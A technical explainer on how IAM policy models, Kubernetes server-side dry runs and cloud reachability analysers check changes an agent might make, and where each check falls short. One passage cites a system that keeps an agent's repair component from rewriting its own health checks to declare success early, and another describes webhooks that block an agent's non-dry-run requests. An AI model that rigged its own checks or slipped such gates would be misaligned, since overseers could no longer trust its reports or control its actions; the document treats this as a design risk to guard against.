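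Checking each policy separately and combining the results can also give the wrong answer, as Barnett and colleagues show. In their example, a role called Ace in account 111 tries to read from a bucket in account 222. Ace's own policy allows it. The bucket's policy allows account 111 but does not mention Ace. AWS permits the request because an account can pass its access on to its roles. But a tool that tested each policy for Ace and required both to allow the request would predict a denial, so a security team relying on it would not know that Ace could read the bucket. The correct model evaluates the bucket's policy twice, once for Ace and once for the account.

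Barnett and colleagues built this into a model that covers combinations of policies. Amazon uses the model internally about two million times a week. To test it, the researchers generated around 1,500 cases in which policies of different types allowed a request, explicitly denied it or did neither. They ran each case through the model, the real engine's code and a program that follows AWS's public documentation. The model and the engine agreed every time. The program was wrong in two edge cases, and AWS has since improved the documentation. An agent that had learned the rules from the earlier documentation could have made the same errors. The tests focused on how AWS combines policies and assumed the existing model of single policies was correct.

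A separate project shows how hard it is to get such a model right. AWS wanted to replace its authorisation engine with a new one that it had proved correct, so it first needed an exact description of how the old one behaved. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues) reports that the team wrote this description from the old engine's code and documentation, then compared it with the old engine on generated requests and found 13 differences. After correcting those, the team ran the new engine alongside the old one on live requests, while the old one still made the real decisions, and found seven more. One arose because the team had left milliseconds out of dates, reasoning that policy changes take seconds to spread, but some of the old engine's decisions depended on milliseconds. Others involved rare cases of wildcards and Unicode text.

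All seven of the later differences came from the description, not the proofs or the tools. The eighth version of the new engine agreed with the old one on 10<sup>15</sup> live requests, and AWS switched to it in 2024. This is very strong evidence for that engine. It is only indirect evidence for Zelkova, which uses a different model, but it suggests that even experts with the source code make mistakes that only real traffic reveals.

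The program that translates policies into formulas can also have bugs. Torlak (2026) warns in *SymCert* that small translation errors can silently make an analysis wrong and are hard to catch by testing alone. To address this, Torlak proved the analyses correct, which took one working day for five analyses that AWS uses. These analyses apply to Cedar, a newer policy language designed to make such proofs easier, and not to IAM policies.

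People outside the cloud companies have less information to check a model against. In *Model Checking Access Control Policies*, Gouglidis, Kagia and Hu (2023) applied a related proof method to Google Cloud's permissions, but had to build their model from limited public information. Their three examples come from Google's website and contain no conditions. Such a model can still expose mistakes in role assignments, but a clean result is little evidence about policies that rely on conditions.

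## What does a Kubernetes server-side dry run check, and where does it stop?

A server-side dry run tests an object against the cluster's actual rules, so it is more faithful to them than a policy simulator, which works from a partial copy. But the dry run stops just before the object is stored, and most of the work of a deployment starts after that.

### The path of a request

In change (b), the agent deploys a new image of the "reports" service and goes from 3 to 6 replicas. Sent as a dry run, the request looks like this:

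```
PATCH /apis/apps/v1/namespaces/reports/deployments/reports?dryRun=All
Content-Type: application/strategic-merge-patch+json

{"spec": {"replicas": 6,
          "template": {"spec": {"containers": [
            {"name": "reports",
             "image": "registry.example.com/reports:2.4"}]}}}}
```

The first line names the Deployment and its *namespace*, a named division of the cluster. The `template` describes the pods that the Deployment should create. The API server then works through these steps:

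1. **Authentication.** The server establishes who sent the request. A cluster can accept several kinds of credentials, and according to Kubernetes' *Authenticating*, the server stops at the first method that succeeds.
2. **Authorisation.** The server checks whether the sender may patch Deployments in this namespace.
3. **Merging and defaulting.** The server merges the patch into the stored Deployment and fills in fields that have default values.
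4. **Mutating admission.** Built-in plugins and the company's own add-ons may alter the object, for example by adding a second container that collects logs.
5. **Schema validation.** The server checks that the object has the required fields and that each value has the right type.
6. **Validating admission.** Further plugins and add-ons inspect the finished object and may reject it, for example because the image comes from an unapproved source.
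7. **Return.** The server would store a real object at this point. In a dry run, it only sends the object back, with the normal status code.

A dry-run request to the Kubernetes API must include the full parameter `?dryRun=All`. Kubernetes treats `?dryRun` with no value as an ordinary request, so an agent that leaves out `=All` actually makes the change. The command-line tool kubectl avoids this risk by adding the full parameter when the user writes `--dry-run=server`.

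An agent also needs to read the returned object, because a dry run can succeed even when the request contains a mistake. Suppose the agent sends a complete replacement for the Deployment and writes `replica: 6` instead of `replicas: 6`. By default, the API server drops unknown fields and returns a warning. It then sets the missing replica count to the default of 1. The dry run succeeds and returns a Deployment with one replica, a third of the service's current size. The same request through kubectl would fail, because kubectl requests strict validation by default. An agent that calls the API directly can request it with `fieldValidation=Strict`.

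Strict validation would not help if the agent forgot to include the replica count, because that field is optional. *Kivi* (Liu, Lim and colleagues, 2023) collects real Kubernetes failures, including one in which users applied an updated file with no replica count and ended up with too few pods.

### What `kubectl diff` adds

The returned object can be long, and most of it will be unchanged. The command `kubectl diff` runs a server-side dry run and prints only the differences between the live object and the returned one. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* explains that the command was added because defaults, merges and add-ons can all produce an object that the file's author did not expect.

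For change (b), the output might include these lines:

```
-  replicas: 8
+  replicas: 6
-        image: registry.example.com/reports:2.3
+        image: registry.example.com/reports:2.4
```

The agent's change was meant to double the service from three replicas to six. But an engineer had manually raised the count to eight that morning because of heavy traffic, so the change would instead cut it from eight to six. A reviewer who saw only the agent's file would have no reason to object to six replicas.

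If an autoscaler manages the number of replicas, the diff is less informative because the autoscaler may soon change the 6 to another number. The Kubernetes documentation advises leaving the `replicas` field out of the file in that case.

Some values in the returned object will differ when the agent makes the real request. They include random names, unique identifiers, creation times and `resourceVersion`, which the server uses to detect conflicting edits. The server may also assign a different network address to a *Service*, the object that gives a group of pods a stable address. An agent that used the dry-run address in a firewall rule would probably open the firewall to the wrong address.

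The Kubernetes documentation also warns against relying on the dry-run value of "any field set by a mutating admission controller". This warning conflicts with one purpose of `kubectl diff`, which is to show the changes these controllers make. The warning matters most when a controller picks a value from a pool or generates a certificate, because the real request may produce a different result. A controller that always inserts the same logging container should do the same in the real request.

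### Client-side dry runs and offline checks

kubectl also offers `--dry-run=client`, which prints the object it would send and never sends it. No admission rule runs, and neither does the server's validation. The two options are easy to confuse because for years a plain `--dry-run` meant the client version. Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for dry runs, set out a plan to phase out the plain form. Many older scripts and tutorials still contain it, and an agent that learned from them may report a successful "dry run" that never reached the cluster. A gate should therefore check which kind the agent ran.

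Offline validators check more than a client-side dry run does, but neither accounts for the particular cluster. In *Context-Instrumental Data Distillation for Kubernetes Manifest Generation*, Kozachok, Bakaev and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write Kubernetes manifests and tested it on 200 tasks. They checked each manifest's syntax, compared it with the Kubernetes 1.30.0 schema, applied a few rules about how objects fit together, and ran two security scanners. The model's output passed every check in 183 cases (91.5%). They did not run a server-side dry run, so this result does not show how many manifests a real cluster with its own admission rules would accept. The test tasks also came from the same synthetic source as the training data.

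An offline check can catch mistakes that the server accepts. Kozachok and colleagues, for example, applied a rule that a Service must select labels that the pods actually have. The API server handles each object separately and will store a Service that selects no pods. An agent can run both kinds of check, and the offline one needs no permission.

### Webhooks that change something else

Many of the add-ons in steps 4 and 6 are *admission webhooks*, programs that the API server calls over the network during admission. Most only inspect or edit the object. Others also change something outside the request, for example by reserving an address from a pool or recording a new image in an inventory. Kubernetes calls these changes *side effects*.

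Side effects can cause trouble even in ordinary requests, because one webhook may reserve an address for an object that a later webhook rejects. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* therefore requires a separate process to find and correct what such webhooks leave behind. A dry run never saves the object, so any side effect would need the same cleanup.

Each webhook's configuration has a field called `sideEffects`, and two values let a dry run proceed:

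- `None` means that calling the webhook never has side effects.
- `NoneOnDryRun` means that the webhook may have side effects but suppresses them when the API server marks a request as a dry run.

If a webhook applies to the request and its `sideEffects` field is not set to `None` or `NoneOnDryRun`, the API server fails the dry run without calling the webhook. Failing is safer than calling the webhook, which could make a real change, or skipping it, which would leave one check out of the result. But an agent that reads the error as a rejection of its change might rewrite a correct Deployment. The agent should instead report that the dry run produced no result and that the webhook's configuration needs to declare its side effects.

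Kubernetes' own plugins had the same problem. The quota plugin, which limits each team's resource use, reduces the remaining allowance as requests come in, so without a fix an agent could have used up a team's quota just by sending dry-run requests. KEP-576 proposed checking every built-in plugin for this problem, and all of them now support dry runs.

Kubernetes guarantees that dry runs have no side effects, but in a cluster with webhooks the guarantee depends on each webhook's side effects being declared correctly, because the API server cannot check what a webhook does elsewhere. Suppose a webhook declares `None` but opens a ticket for each new image. Engineers who do one dry run a week might never notice, but an agent that repeats the dry run twenty times while correcting its file would open twenty tickets.

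A webhook can also run on only one of the two requests. If its owner sets its failure policy to `Ignore`, the API server proceeds without it when it doesn't respond in time (ten seconds by default). A dry run could therefore pass while the webhook was down, and the real request could fail a few minutes later when it was back. Under the default policy, `Fail`, the API server would reject the dry run instead.

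### Rehearsing without permission to act

A dry run needs the same permission as the real request, so an agent with read-only access cannot dry-run change (b). It can run `kubectl auth can-i patch deployments -n reports`, which prints "yes" or "no". This command checks only authorisation, so a "yes" doesn't show whether the cluster would accept the new Deployment.

A separate service can hold the write permission that dry runs require, run them for the agent and return the results, so that the agent never holds a credential that could change the cluster.

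Another option is to give the agent the permission but block its real requests at admission. The API server sends a webhook the requester's username and whether the request is a dry run, so a company could write a validating webhook that rejects every request from the agent's identity that isn't a dry run. The webhook would have to cover every type of object the agent can write, and its failure policy would have to be `Fail`, or the agent's real requests would get through whenever the webhook was down. The agent must also lack permission to edit the webhook's configuration.

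### How change (b) fails after a clean dry run

Suppose the dry run of change (b) succeeds, the diff looks right and the agent sends the real request. The API server stores the Deployment, and other components start acting on it.

| What happens next | Which component does it | How change (b) can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the new pods | Deployment and ReplicaSet controllers | A quota or security policy rejects the pods |
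| Choosing a machine, or *node*, for each pod | Scheduler | No node has room |
| Downloading the image and starting the container | *Kubelet*, the program that manages pods on each node | The image does not exist, or the node may not download it |
| Checking the container's health | Kubelet | The new version never becomes ready |

These components all work from stored objects, so a dry run gives them nothing to act on. *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, a guide for Knative, an add-on for running services on Kubernetes, explains that no pods start and nothing contacts external systems to look up the image.

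The Kubernetes documentation lists six common reasons for a Deployment to get stuck: insufficient quota, failed readiness checks, image download errors, insufficient permissions, limits on pod size, and a badly configured application. All six affect Deployments that the API server has already accepted, so a clean dry run does not rule out any of them.

A server-side dry run doesn't check that the container image exists, because the API server treats a name like `reports:2.4` as plain text. If the agent meant `2.4.0` and there is no image called `2.4`, the dry run succeeds but every new pod fails to start. Kubernetes' documentation has a similar example with ten replicas, where up to three extra pods are allowed during an update and at most two can be missing. After an update to an image that the cluster cannot find, eight old pods are still running and five new ones are waiting. Users would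 probably notice little, but the update never finishes.

A server-side dry run doesn't check whether any node has room for a pod. In the iximiuz Labs tutorial *Lesson in Kubelings*, a Deployment's new version requests 64 CPUs per pod because someone copied the settings from another environment. The number is valid, so admission accepts it, but no node is that large. The Deployment is set to keep all the old pods running until a new one is ready, so the one new pod waits indefinitely while the old ones keep running.

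**Health checks.** The new version of "reports" may start but fail to do its job, for example because it expects a database column that does not exist yet. Kubernetes counts a container as running as long as its main process has not exited (Kubernetes, 2025). A *readiness probe*, a test that the kubelet repeats, keeps traffic from reaching a pod until the pod passes. If the probe tests the database, the new pods never become ready and most of the old ones stay in service. Without a probe, Kubernetes replaces all the old pods with broken ones and reports a successful update. The dry run accepts the update with or without a probe, but it returns the pod template, so an agent can at least confirm that a probe is there before going ahead.

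In all three cases the agent has to watch what happens after the change. `kubectl rollout status` returns an error if the update makes no progress before a deadline, but Kubernetes only records the stall and does not go back to the old version. The command returns success once all the new pods are available. If the Deployment has no readiness probe, this shows little more than that the pods' containers started.

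An agent that writes its own health checks could make them too easy to pass. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that deploys and repairs Kubernetes applications. One part of the system writes the checks from a person's description of a healthy application, and a separate part makes the repairs, so that the part making repairs cannot redefine the checks to declare success early.

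### Rules that apply only to pods

A server-side dry run validates quotas, as Knative states, but only those that apply to the object in the request. A dry run fails if its Deployment would exceed a limit on the number of Deployments. A limit on the number of pods applies only when the pods are created. Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* states that a Deployment that needs more than the quota allows is still accepted, but may not get all its pods. The dry run for six replicas therefore succeeds even if the "reports" namespace has a limit of five pods.

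The same gap affects limits on the size of individual pods, which Kubernetes applies to pods and storage requests. It also affects Pod Security Admission, a built-in plugin that blocks pods with dangerous settings. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission*, the plugin's enforce mode applies only to pods, while its warning mode also applies to Deployments. If the administrator has turned on warnings, the dry run of a forbidden Deployment succeeds with a warning. If only enforcement is on, the dry run succeeds without one, and the plugin then rejects every pod. A gate that checks only the status code will miss the problem in both cases.

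An agent can close much of this gap by copying the pod template out of the Deployment, turning it into a pod object and sending that as a second dry run. The pod then goes through the rules for pods. But this has three weaknesses:

- Dry runs do not add up. If the quota has room for one more pod, six dry runs of one pod each will all succeed, because none of them uses any of the quota.
- The agent needs permission to create pods, which is a powerful permission because a pod can run almost any program.
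- Administrators can exempt particular users from Pod Security Admission. If the agent's identity is exempt, its dry run succeeds, but the ReplicaSet controller creates the real pods under a different identity, and the plugin may reject them.

### Objects that depend on other objects

The Kubernetes API accepts changes to one object at a time, so kubectl sends a separate request for each object in a file. In a real deployment, a request can rely on objects created by earlier requests, but a dry run doesn't create those objects.

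Suppose the agent wants to move "reports" to a new namespace, and its file creates the namespace and then the Deployment. The dry run of the namespace succeeds but doesn't create it, so the dry run of the Deployment fails, even though the real deployment would have worked. The agent can avoid this false alarm by creating the namespace for real, which is usually harmless, before it dry-runs the Deployment.

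A dry run can also miss failures caused by missing objects. Pods often read their settings from a separate object called a *ConfigMap*. The API server does not check that a ConfigMap exists when a Deployment refers to it. If the new version of "reports" needs a ConfigMap that nobody has created, the dry run succeeds but the containers cannot start.

A missing ConfigMap is easy to check for in advance. Li and colleagues give the code for a small program that lists every ConfigMap mentioned in a cluster's Deployments and reports the missing ones. Their agent runs such programs to detect faults in live applications, but the same check would work on the object that a dry run returns.

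### Simulating the scheduler

A scheduler simulator can test whether the cluster has room for the six pods. *Introducing kube-scheduler-simulator* (Nakada, 2025) describes one developed within the Kubernetes project. It runs a modified scheduler that records why it chose each node. The scheduler first removes the nodes that cannot take the pod, then scores the rest on several criteria and picks the one with the highest total. In Nakada's example, two nodes pass the first stage and score 399 and 449, so the pod goes to the node that scored 449. The difference comes entirely from how much CPU and memory each node has free and how evenly the pod would use them.

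The simulator can import objects from a production cluster or copy them continuously. Nakada argues that a small test cluster is a poor substitute, because the scheduler may place a pod on the right node there for reasons that do not hold in production.

A case from Liu and colleagues shows what such a simulation could find in the scaling half of change (b). A cluster has three nodes, two in zone A and one in zone B. The Deployment has two rules: the number of pods on any two nodes may differ by at most one, and so may the number in the two zones. With three replicas, each node has one pod and both rules hold. The agent then asks for six:

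| Pod | Node 1 (zone A) | Node 2 (zone A) | Node 3 (zone B) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | Both rules hold |
| Fourth | 1 | 1 | 2 | Both rules hold |
| Fifth | 2 | 1 | 2 | Both rules hold |
| Sixth | – | – | – | No node is allowed |

A sixth pod in zone A would bring that zone to 4 pods, while the other zone has 2. Putting the pod on node 3 would bring that node to 3 pods, while node 2 has 1. Either placement breaks a rule, so the pod waits indefinitely, even if every node is nearly empty. A dry run would accept the Deployment because each rule is valid by itself.

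Other tools simulate more of the cluster. *Open-Simulator* simulates deploying an application to a running cluster and calculates how many nodes to add if the application does not fit. KWOK (Kubernetes WithOut Kubelet) runs a real control plane with virtual nodes. *A Kubernetes Scheduler Plugin for Cluster-Wide Placement Optimisation* (2026) describes using KWOK to simulate whole clusters on a single machine. This is possible because KWOK runs no containers, which also means it cannot reveal a missing image or a crashing program.

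Habibi and Leon-Garcia (2026) took this limit into account in *ARBITER*, where they tested a system that lets a language model propose repairs to a Kubernetes cluster. They used KWOK to study how the control plane handles large clusters, but used a live four-node cluster to measure how well the repairs worked.

### Checking how controllers interact

Simulating the scheduler alone can miss problems that arise when several controllers act on the same pods. In another case from Liu and colleagues, the scheduler spread ten pods over five nodes but could not satisfy all of its rules for an even spread, which it treated as preferences. The descheduler, which removes badly placed pods, treated the same rules as strict and removed some pods. The Deployment controller replaced them, the scheduler put the replacements in similar places, and the cycle began again. A scheduler simulator would have shown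 all ten pods successfully placed.

Liu and colleagues' tool, Kivi, looks for such cycles with a *model checker*, a program that tries every possible order of events in a simplified model. The user supplies the cluster's configuration and chooses a requirement, such as a minimum number of pods. Kivi then searches for a sequence of events that breaks the requirement, starting with very small clusters and gradually adding nodes and pods.

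Liu and colleagues tested Kivi on eight cases based on real failures, along with corrected versions of each. Kivi found the right problem in every failing case and reported nothing in the corrected ones. Most searches took under 100 seconds, and the longest took less than 25 minutes. They also reproduced seven of the cases in an emulated Kubernetes cluster and compared the logs with the sequences of actions Kivi predicted. All the actions matched in five cases, and 97.8% and 81.6% matched in the other two. The case with the 81.6% match used an autoscaler, and the match was lower partly because Kivi's model reduces the number of pods faster than the real autoscaler does.

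These results are encouraging, but the test had only eight cases and was not independent of the tool's design. No failure in the set needed more than three nodes and six pods to appear, so Liu and colleagues set the search to cover six nodes, twice that maximum, and then measured Kivi on the same cases. They acknowledge that some failures may appear only in larger clusters. Better evidence of Kivi's value is that it found two previously unreported faults in the descheduler, one of which a maintainer has confirmed.

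Kivi models six controllers as they worked in 2023. It leaves out image downloads, so a misspelt image name would pass a search with Kivi, as it would a dry run and a scheduler simulation. The agent can catch the error by looking up the name in the image registry before making the change. Starting a single pod with the new image is a stronger test, because it also shows whether a node has the credentials to download the image and whether the program starts. But the pod actually runs, so it can do damage if it connects to the production database.

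## How does a reachability analyser decide that a packet could arrive?

A reachability analyser translates a network's configuration into rules about packets, then searches for a packet and a path that satisfy all the rules. It reports "reachable" if it finds such a combination and "blocked" if it shows that none exists. Both results depend on how completely the rules describe the real network.

### Turning a network into rules

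AWS's Reachability Analyzer uses a model called Tiros. Backes, Bayless and colleagues, in *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* (2019), explain that Tiros combines three inputs into one logical formula:

- a *specification* of how each kind of component behaves, such as the order in which a firewall applies its rules
- a *snapshot* of one customer's network, including its machines, route tables and firewall rules
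- a *query*, such as whether anyone on the internet can connect to a server on TCP port 22.

AWS's engineers write the specification. AWS already had more than 30 kinds of virtual network component in 2019, and one version of the specification contains over 240 rules.

Every packet has a *header*, the part that routers and firewalls read. Tiros treats the header as five unknown numbers: the protocol, the source and destination addresses, and the source and destination ports. These take up 104 bits, so there are about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> possible headers. Nobody could send them all as a test, but a solver can rule out huge groups of them at a time.

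The analyser models the network as a graph in which each node is a component and each edge is a step that a packet might take. The configuration determines which packet headers each step allows. For example, a packet can leave a server's network interface only if its source address is the address of that interface. Route tables, security groups and gateways add similar conditions. AWS's *Reachability Analyzer explanation codes* lists dozens of reasons why a step can fail. One is that an internet gateway does not let out packets from machines without a public address.

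Tiros passes the formula to MonoSAT, an SMT solver like those that check IAM policies, except that it can also reason about paths through a graph. MonoSAT looks for a packet header that satisfies the conditions of every step on some path from the source to the destination.

### Change (c) as a worked case

In change (c), the agent opens TCP port 5432 from the "reports" service to its database. Suppose the service has the address 10.0.0.5 in one *subnet*, which is a range of addresses within the virtual network, and the database has the address 10.0.1.5 in another. Each subnet has a *network access list*, which filters everything that enters or leaves it. In simplified form, the constraints are:

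```
Query: protocol = TCP, dstPort = 5432, from reports to database

reports -> app subnet      needs  srcAdr = 10.0.0.5
                           and    the service's security group lets it out
app subnet -> db subnet    needs  dstAdr starts with 10.0.1   (route table)
                           and    both access lists let it through
db subnet -> database      needs  dstAdr = 10.0.1.5
                           and    the database's security group lets it in
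```

Assume that the service's security group lets everything out and that both access lists allow this traffic. The database's security group currently lets in only an administrator's machine, and change (c) adds the service:

```
Before:  protocol = TCP AND dstPort = 5432 AND srcAdr = 10.0.0.9
After:   protocol = TCP AND dstPort = 5432
         AND (srcAdr = 10.0.0.9 OR srcAdr = 10.0.0.5)
```

Before the change, the first step needs the source address 10.0.0.5 and the last step needs 10.0.0.9. No header can have both, and the graph contains no other path, so the result is "blocked". After the change, the solver can satisfy everything:

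```
protocol = TCP
srcAdr = 10.0.0.5    srcPort = 50000
dstAdr = 10.0.1.5    dstPort = 5432
path: reports -> app subnet -> db subnet -> database
```

None of the rules mentions the source port, so the solver can pick any value for it. It would do the same with the destination port if the agent left that out of the query. If the database server also accepted connections on port 443, the result could be "reachable" even with port 5432 closed. According to Google Cloud's *Measuring reachability*, Google's equivalent tool assumes port 80, the usual port for web traffic, if the user doesn't name one.

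A real version of change (c) would probably name the service's security group instead of its address, because Kubernetes gives pods new addresses when it replaces them. The solver handles such a rule the same way, with a condition on the source's security group.

Some components change a packet's header. For example, a NAT (network address translation) gateway, which lets private machines contact the internet, replaces each packet's source address with its own. A single header can't have two source addresses, so Tiros makes several copies of the graph, each with its own header. A packet that goes through the gateway moves from the first copy to the second, where it has the new address.

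These searches are usually fast. On 10,000 network snapshots from December 2018, MonoSAT took a median of 1.39 seconds and a maximum of 2.6. Listing every open path can take much longer, because each path needs a separate search. MonoSAT handled most of the artificial networks of 100,000 servers that Backes, Bayless and colleagues generated, but it took almost an hour on one network of 10,000 servers with a very large number of paths. Another solver, Soufflé, took 81 seconds on that network. These tests measured speed, and the paper does not compare Tiros's results with what happened to real packets.

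A "blocked" result also depends on the solver making no mistakes. *DRAT Proofs of Unsatisfiability for SAT Modulo Monotonic Theories* (2024) describes how to make this kind of solver produce a proof that a separate program can check. The method worked on a set of hard "blocked" queries from several weeks of Tiros's use at AWS. As with the proofs about IAM policies, a checked proof rules out an error in the search but not in the model.

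### How the analyser explains a blocked path

An agent that gets a "blocked" result needs to know what to change. *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths*, by Bayless, Backes and colleagues, describes how Reachability Analyzer looks for a set of settings that would open a complete path if all of them were changed, leaving out any that don't need to change. It then displays the whole path and marks the settings that block it.

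This makes the tool useful before change (c), even though it analyses the current network and not a proposed configuration. If the result lists only the database's security group, then according to the model, opening port 5432 there should be enough. If the access list of the database's subnet also blocks the port, the result lists both obstacles, and the agent learns that change (c) would not be enough on its own. Many older tools stop at the first obstacle, so they would list only the access list, which the packet reaches first. The agent would then discover the second obstacle only after removing the first.

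Bayless and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 randomly chosen "blocked" queries from real customers. It found a complete path for 63.2% of them and a partial one for 7.4%. In most of the rest, the source and destination were in networks with no connection between them, which the tool detects separately. Of the complete paths, 60% had a single obstacle and 97% had at most three. However, AWS warns in the user guide that other components might also be blocking the path.

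Following such an explanation automatically is risky for an agent, because there can be several ways to open a path. In one example from the paper, a server with no public address can't reach the internet. The tool may first suggest the shorter path, which would require giving the server a public address and loosening its security group. A longer path through an existing NAT gateway needs only a new route and keeps the server private. Either change would make the result "reachable", and the solver isn't told which one the company would accept. The user can ask for a path that includes the NAT gateway, but an agent has to know that the company wants this.

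### One path or any path

Suppose that in change (c) the agent mistakenly opens port 5432 to every address that starts with 10.0, which covers the whole virtual network. Reachability Analyzer still correctly returns "reachable" for the path from "reports" to the database, but hundreds of other machines may now be able to connect to the database.

AWS has a second tool, Network Access Analyzer, for finding unintended access. The user describes a kind of path, called a *scope*, instead of naming two endpoints, and the tool lists the paths that match. AWS's *Amazon VPC Reachability Analyzer and Amazon VPC Network Access Analyzer* (2025) gives the example of a scope that matches any path from a company's web applications to the internet that bypasses the firewall. For change (c), the scope could be any path to the database on port 5432 that starts somewhere other than the "reports" service. The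 tool would then list the paths that the overly broad rule allows.

Since May 2025, Reachability Analyzer has been able to do a narrower version of this. According to AWS's *Amazon VPC Reachability Analyzer now supports resource exclusion* (2025), the user can exclude a component, such as the firewall, and run the analysis again. If the result is still "reachable", a path around the firewall exists. Without the exclusion, the tool shows only the shortest path, so an agent that closed that path could leave a longer one open.

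Neither kind of check shows what someone could do in several stages. An attacker whose machine can't reach the database might be able to log in to the "reports" server and connect from there. Tiros can express this with a rule that refers to itself: one machine can tunnel to another if it can log in to it directly, or if it can tunnel to a third machine that can. But a query about a single packet from the attacker's machine to the database doesn't include that rule, so a "blocked" result is weaker evidence of security than it may appear.

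### Google's and Azure's analysers

Google Cloud's Connectivity Tests simulates one packet instead of solving for an unknown one. The user supplies the source, destination, protocol and port. According to Google Cloud's *Connectivity Tests overview*, the tool follows the packet through a series of states, checking the relevant firewall rules and routes at each step. If the packet could take several paths, for example because the destination is a load balancer that spreads traffic over several servers, the tool follows each path separately.

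Each simulated packet ends in one of four states:

- *Deliver*: the packet reached the destination.
- *Drop*: a rule or a missing route stopped it.
- *Forward*: it entered a network whose configuration the tool can't see.
- *Abort*: the analysis stopped, for example because the user lacked permission to read part of the configuration.

The tool combines these into an overall result, which can be Reachable, Unreachable, Ambiguous or Undetermined. Google Cloud's *Configuration analysis states* contradicts itself by listing Forward under both Reachable and Undetermined. If the "reports" database is in the company's own data centre, a packet sent to it could end in Forward, and an agent might count the result as a pass. A gate should therefore check for Deliver and not only for Reachable.

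Azure's network verifier, like the AWS tools, analyses configuration without sending packets. Microsoft's *Verify resource reachability with network verifier* explains that a query can cover ranges of addresses and ports, so the result may be that all, some or none of the packets could arrive. If the result is "some", an agent needs to check further, because port 5432 may be among those that fail.

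According to Microsoft, the verifier can analyse every network resource within the scope its administrator has set, even if the person or agent running it doesn't have permission to read those resources. This is an advantage for agents with narrow credentials, which may get an Undetermined result from Google's tool if they lack those permissions.

### Where the models differ from real networks

Most of the limits that the providers document arise because the tool doesn't model a feature, doesn't read some part of the network's current state, or doesn't search every path. The table below shows which wrong result each limit can produce. It draws on the user guides for Reachability Analyzer and Connectivity Tests, Microsoft's list of supported features, and AWS's *How Network Access Analyzer works* (2026). Network Access Analyzer only lists the paths it finds, so the table counts a path missing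 from that list as "blocked".

| Cause | What the tool leaves out | Tool | Wrong result it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature not modelled | IPv6, the newer form of internet address | Both AWS tools | False "blocked" |
| | Firewall rules based on domain names or packet contents | Reachability Analyzer, Connectivity Tests, network verifier | Either, depending on what the rule does |
| | All rules of AWS's Network Firewall | Network Access Analyzer | False "reachable" |
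| | Cloud Armor, Google's filter for web traffic | Connectivity Tests | False "reachable" |
| | Customers' own machines that forward traffic | Network Access Analyzer | False "blocked" |
| | Paths that leave one virtual network and enter another over the internet | Both AWS tools | False "blocked" |
| State not read | Whether the servers behind a load balancer are healthy | Both AWS tools | False "reachable" |
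| | Networks outside Google Cloud | Connectivity Tests | False "reachable" |
| | Connections that a firewall already allows | Connectivity Tests | False "blocked" |
| | Security groups in another account's network | Reachability Analyzer | False "blocked" |
| Partial search | Replies | Network Access Analyzer; Reachability Analyzer on some paths | False "reachable" |
| | Paths with very many components | Network Access Analyzer | False "blocked" |
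| | Findings beyond a representative sample | Network Access Analyzer | False "blocked" |

How much harm each error does depends on what the agent wants to know. If the question is whether "reports" can contact its database, a false "reachable" is a missed failure and a false "blocked" is a false alarm. If the question is whether anyone else can contact the database, a false "blocked" is the missed failure. Network Access Analyzer is mainly for the second kind of question, and most of its limits produce false "blocked" results, so an empty list of findings is weaker evidence than one with entries. The tool's inability to read firewall rules is less dangerous, because it only makes the tool report extra paths that the firewall would stop.

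A reachability analyser can miss a working path if its model lacks a feature that the network uses. AWS Reachability Analyzer doesn't support IPv6, so if two machines can communicate only over IPv6, it returns "no path", and an agent might open an unnecessary IPv4 route to fix a connection that already works. Google's and Azure's tools both support IPv6.

Reachability Analyzer can evaluate firewall rules based on addresses, ports and protocols, but not rules that look for particular domain names or suspicious contents. If a path includes one of those rules, the tool adds a message to the path details. Google's tool similarly returns a warning if an unsupported firewall rule could affect the traffic. An approval check that uses only the "reachable" result would miss both the message and the warning.

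A company can also set up an ordinary virtual machine as a router or firewall. The cloud provider can see that the machine exists but not how its software forwards packets. Google Cloud's *Frequently asked questions* says that Connectivity Tests can't test this configuration, although it can help find faults on the route to that machine. An agent could mistake a successful test of the route to that machine for a test of the whole path.

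The "reports" service has a similar problem because it runs in Kubernetes, where *network policies* can restrict which pods communicate with each other and with outside machines. AWS's list of components that Reachability Analyzer can place on a path includes nothing from inside a Kubernetes cluster, so the agent has to start the analysis from a node or its network interface. A network policy that stops the pods from contacting the database would therefore produce a false "reachable". According to Google Cloud, its tool does evaluate these policies, but only if the user chooses a pod as the endpoint and not a service behind a load balancer. An analysis from one node also covers only that node's path, and after change (b) the six pods may be running on nodes in several subnets with different route tables and access lists.

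Many firewalls keep a record of the connections they have allowed and let the replies through without a separate rule. Google keeps this record in the data plane, where Connectivity Tests can't read it. If an agent tests the path from a database back to the service that connected to it, the tool may report a Drop because of a firewall rule, even though real replies would get through. The tool can account for replies if the test starts from the side that opens the connection, so an agent should test in that direction.

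If two connected virtual networks belong to different accounts and Reachability Analyzer can't read one of them, it assumes that rules naming a security group in that network deny the traffic. The agent may then see "blocked" for a connection that works.

**Paths that the search skips.** A database connection needs packets to travel both ways. Security groups automatically allow replies on connections they have allowed, but network access lists need a separate rule for replies. In change (c), the service's request goes from port 50000 to port 5432, and the reply goes back to port 50000. If the access list of the database's subnet allows outbound packets only to port 443, it blocks the reply. For TCP, Reachability Analyzer leaves out replies when the path crosses the route table of a transit gateway, a hub that connects several virtual networks. Network Access Analyzer always leaves them out.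 In either case, an agent can analyse the reverse path separately.

Network Access Analyzer also returns only a sample of the matching paths, and AWS does not guarantee the same sample the next time. An agent that closes every path on the list should run the analysis again, since there may be more. Different findings from two runs don't prove that the network has changed.

### What Google's live probes add

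Connectivity Tests can also test the data plane by sending real packets, called *probes*, where the network setup allows it. The result is "reachable" if at least 95% of the probes get through, "unreachable" if none do, and "partially reachable" for anything in between. The tool also measures how long the packets take.

The threshold allows for a few lost packets, but it can hide a fault that affects only some of the paths. If the destination is a load balancer, each probe goes to a randomly chosen server behind it. Suppose there are 20 servers and a firewall rule cuts one of them off from the client, so about one connection in 20 fails. If the test sends 50 probes, the probability that none of them goes to the blocked server is 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%. But the test still passes if two probes are lost, because 48 out of 50 is 96%. The probability that at most two probes go to the blocked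 server is about 54%, so the test would return "reachable" more often than not.

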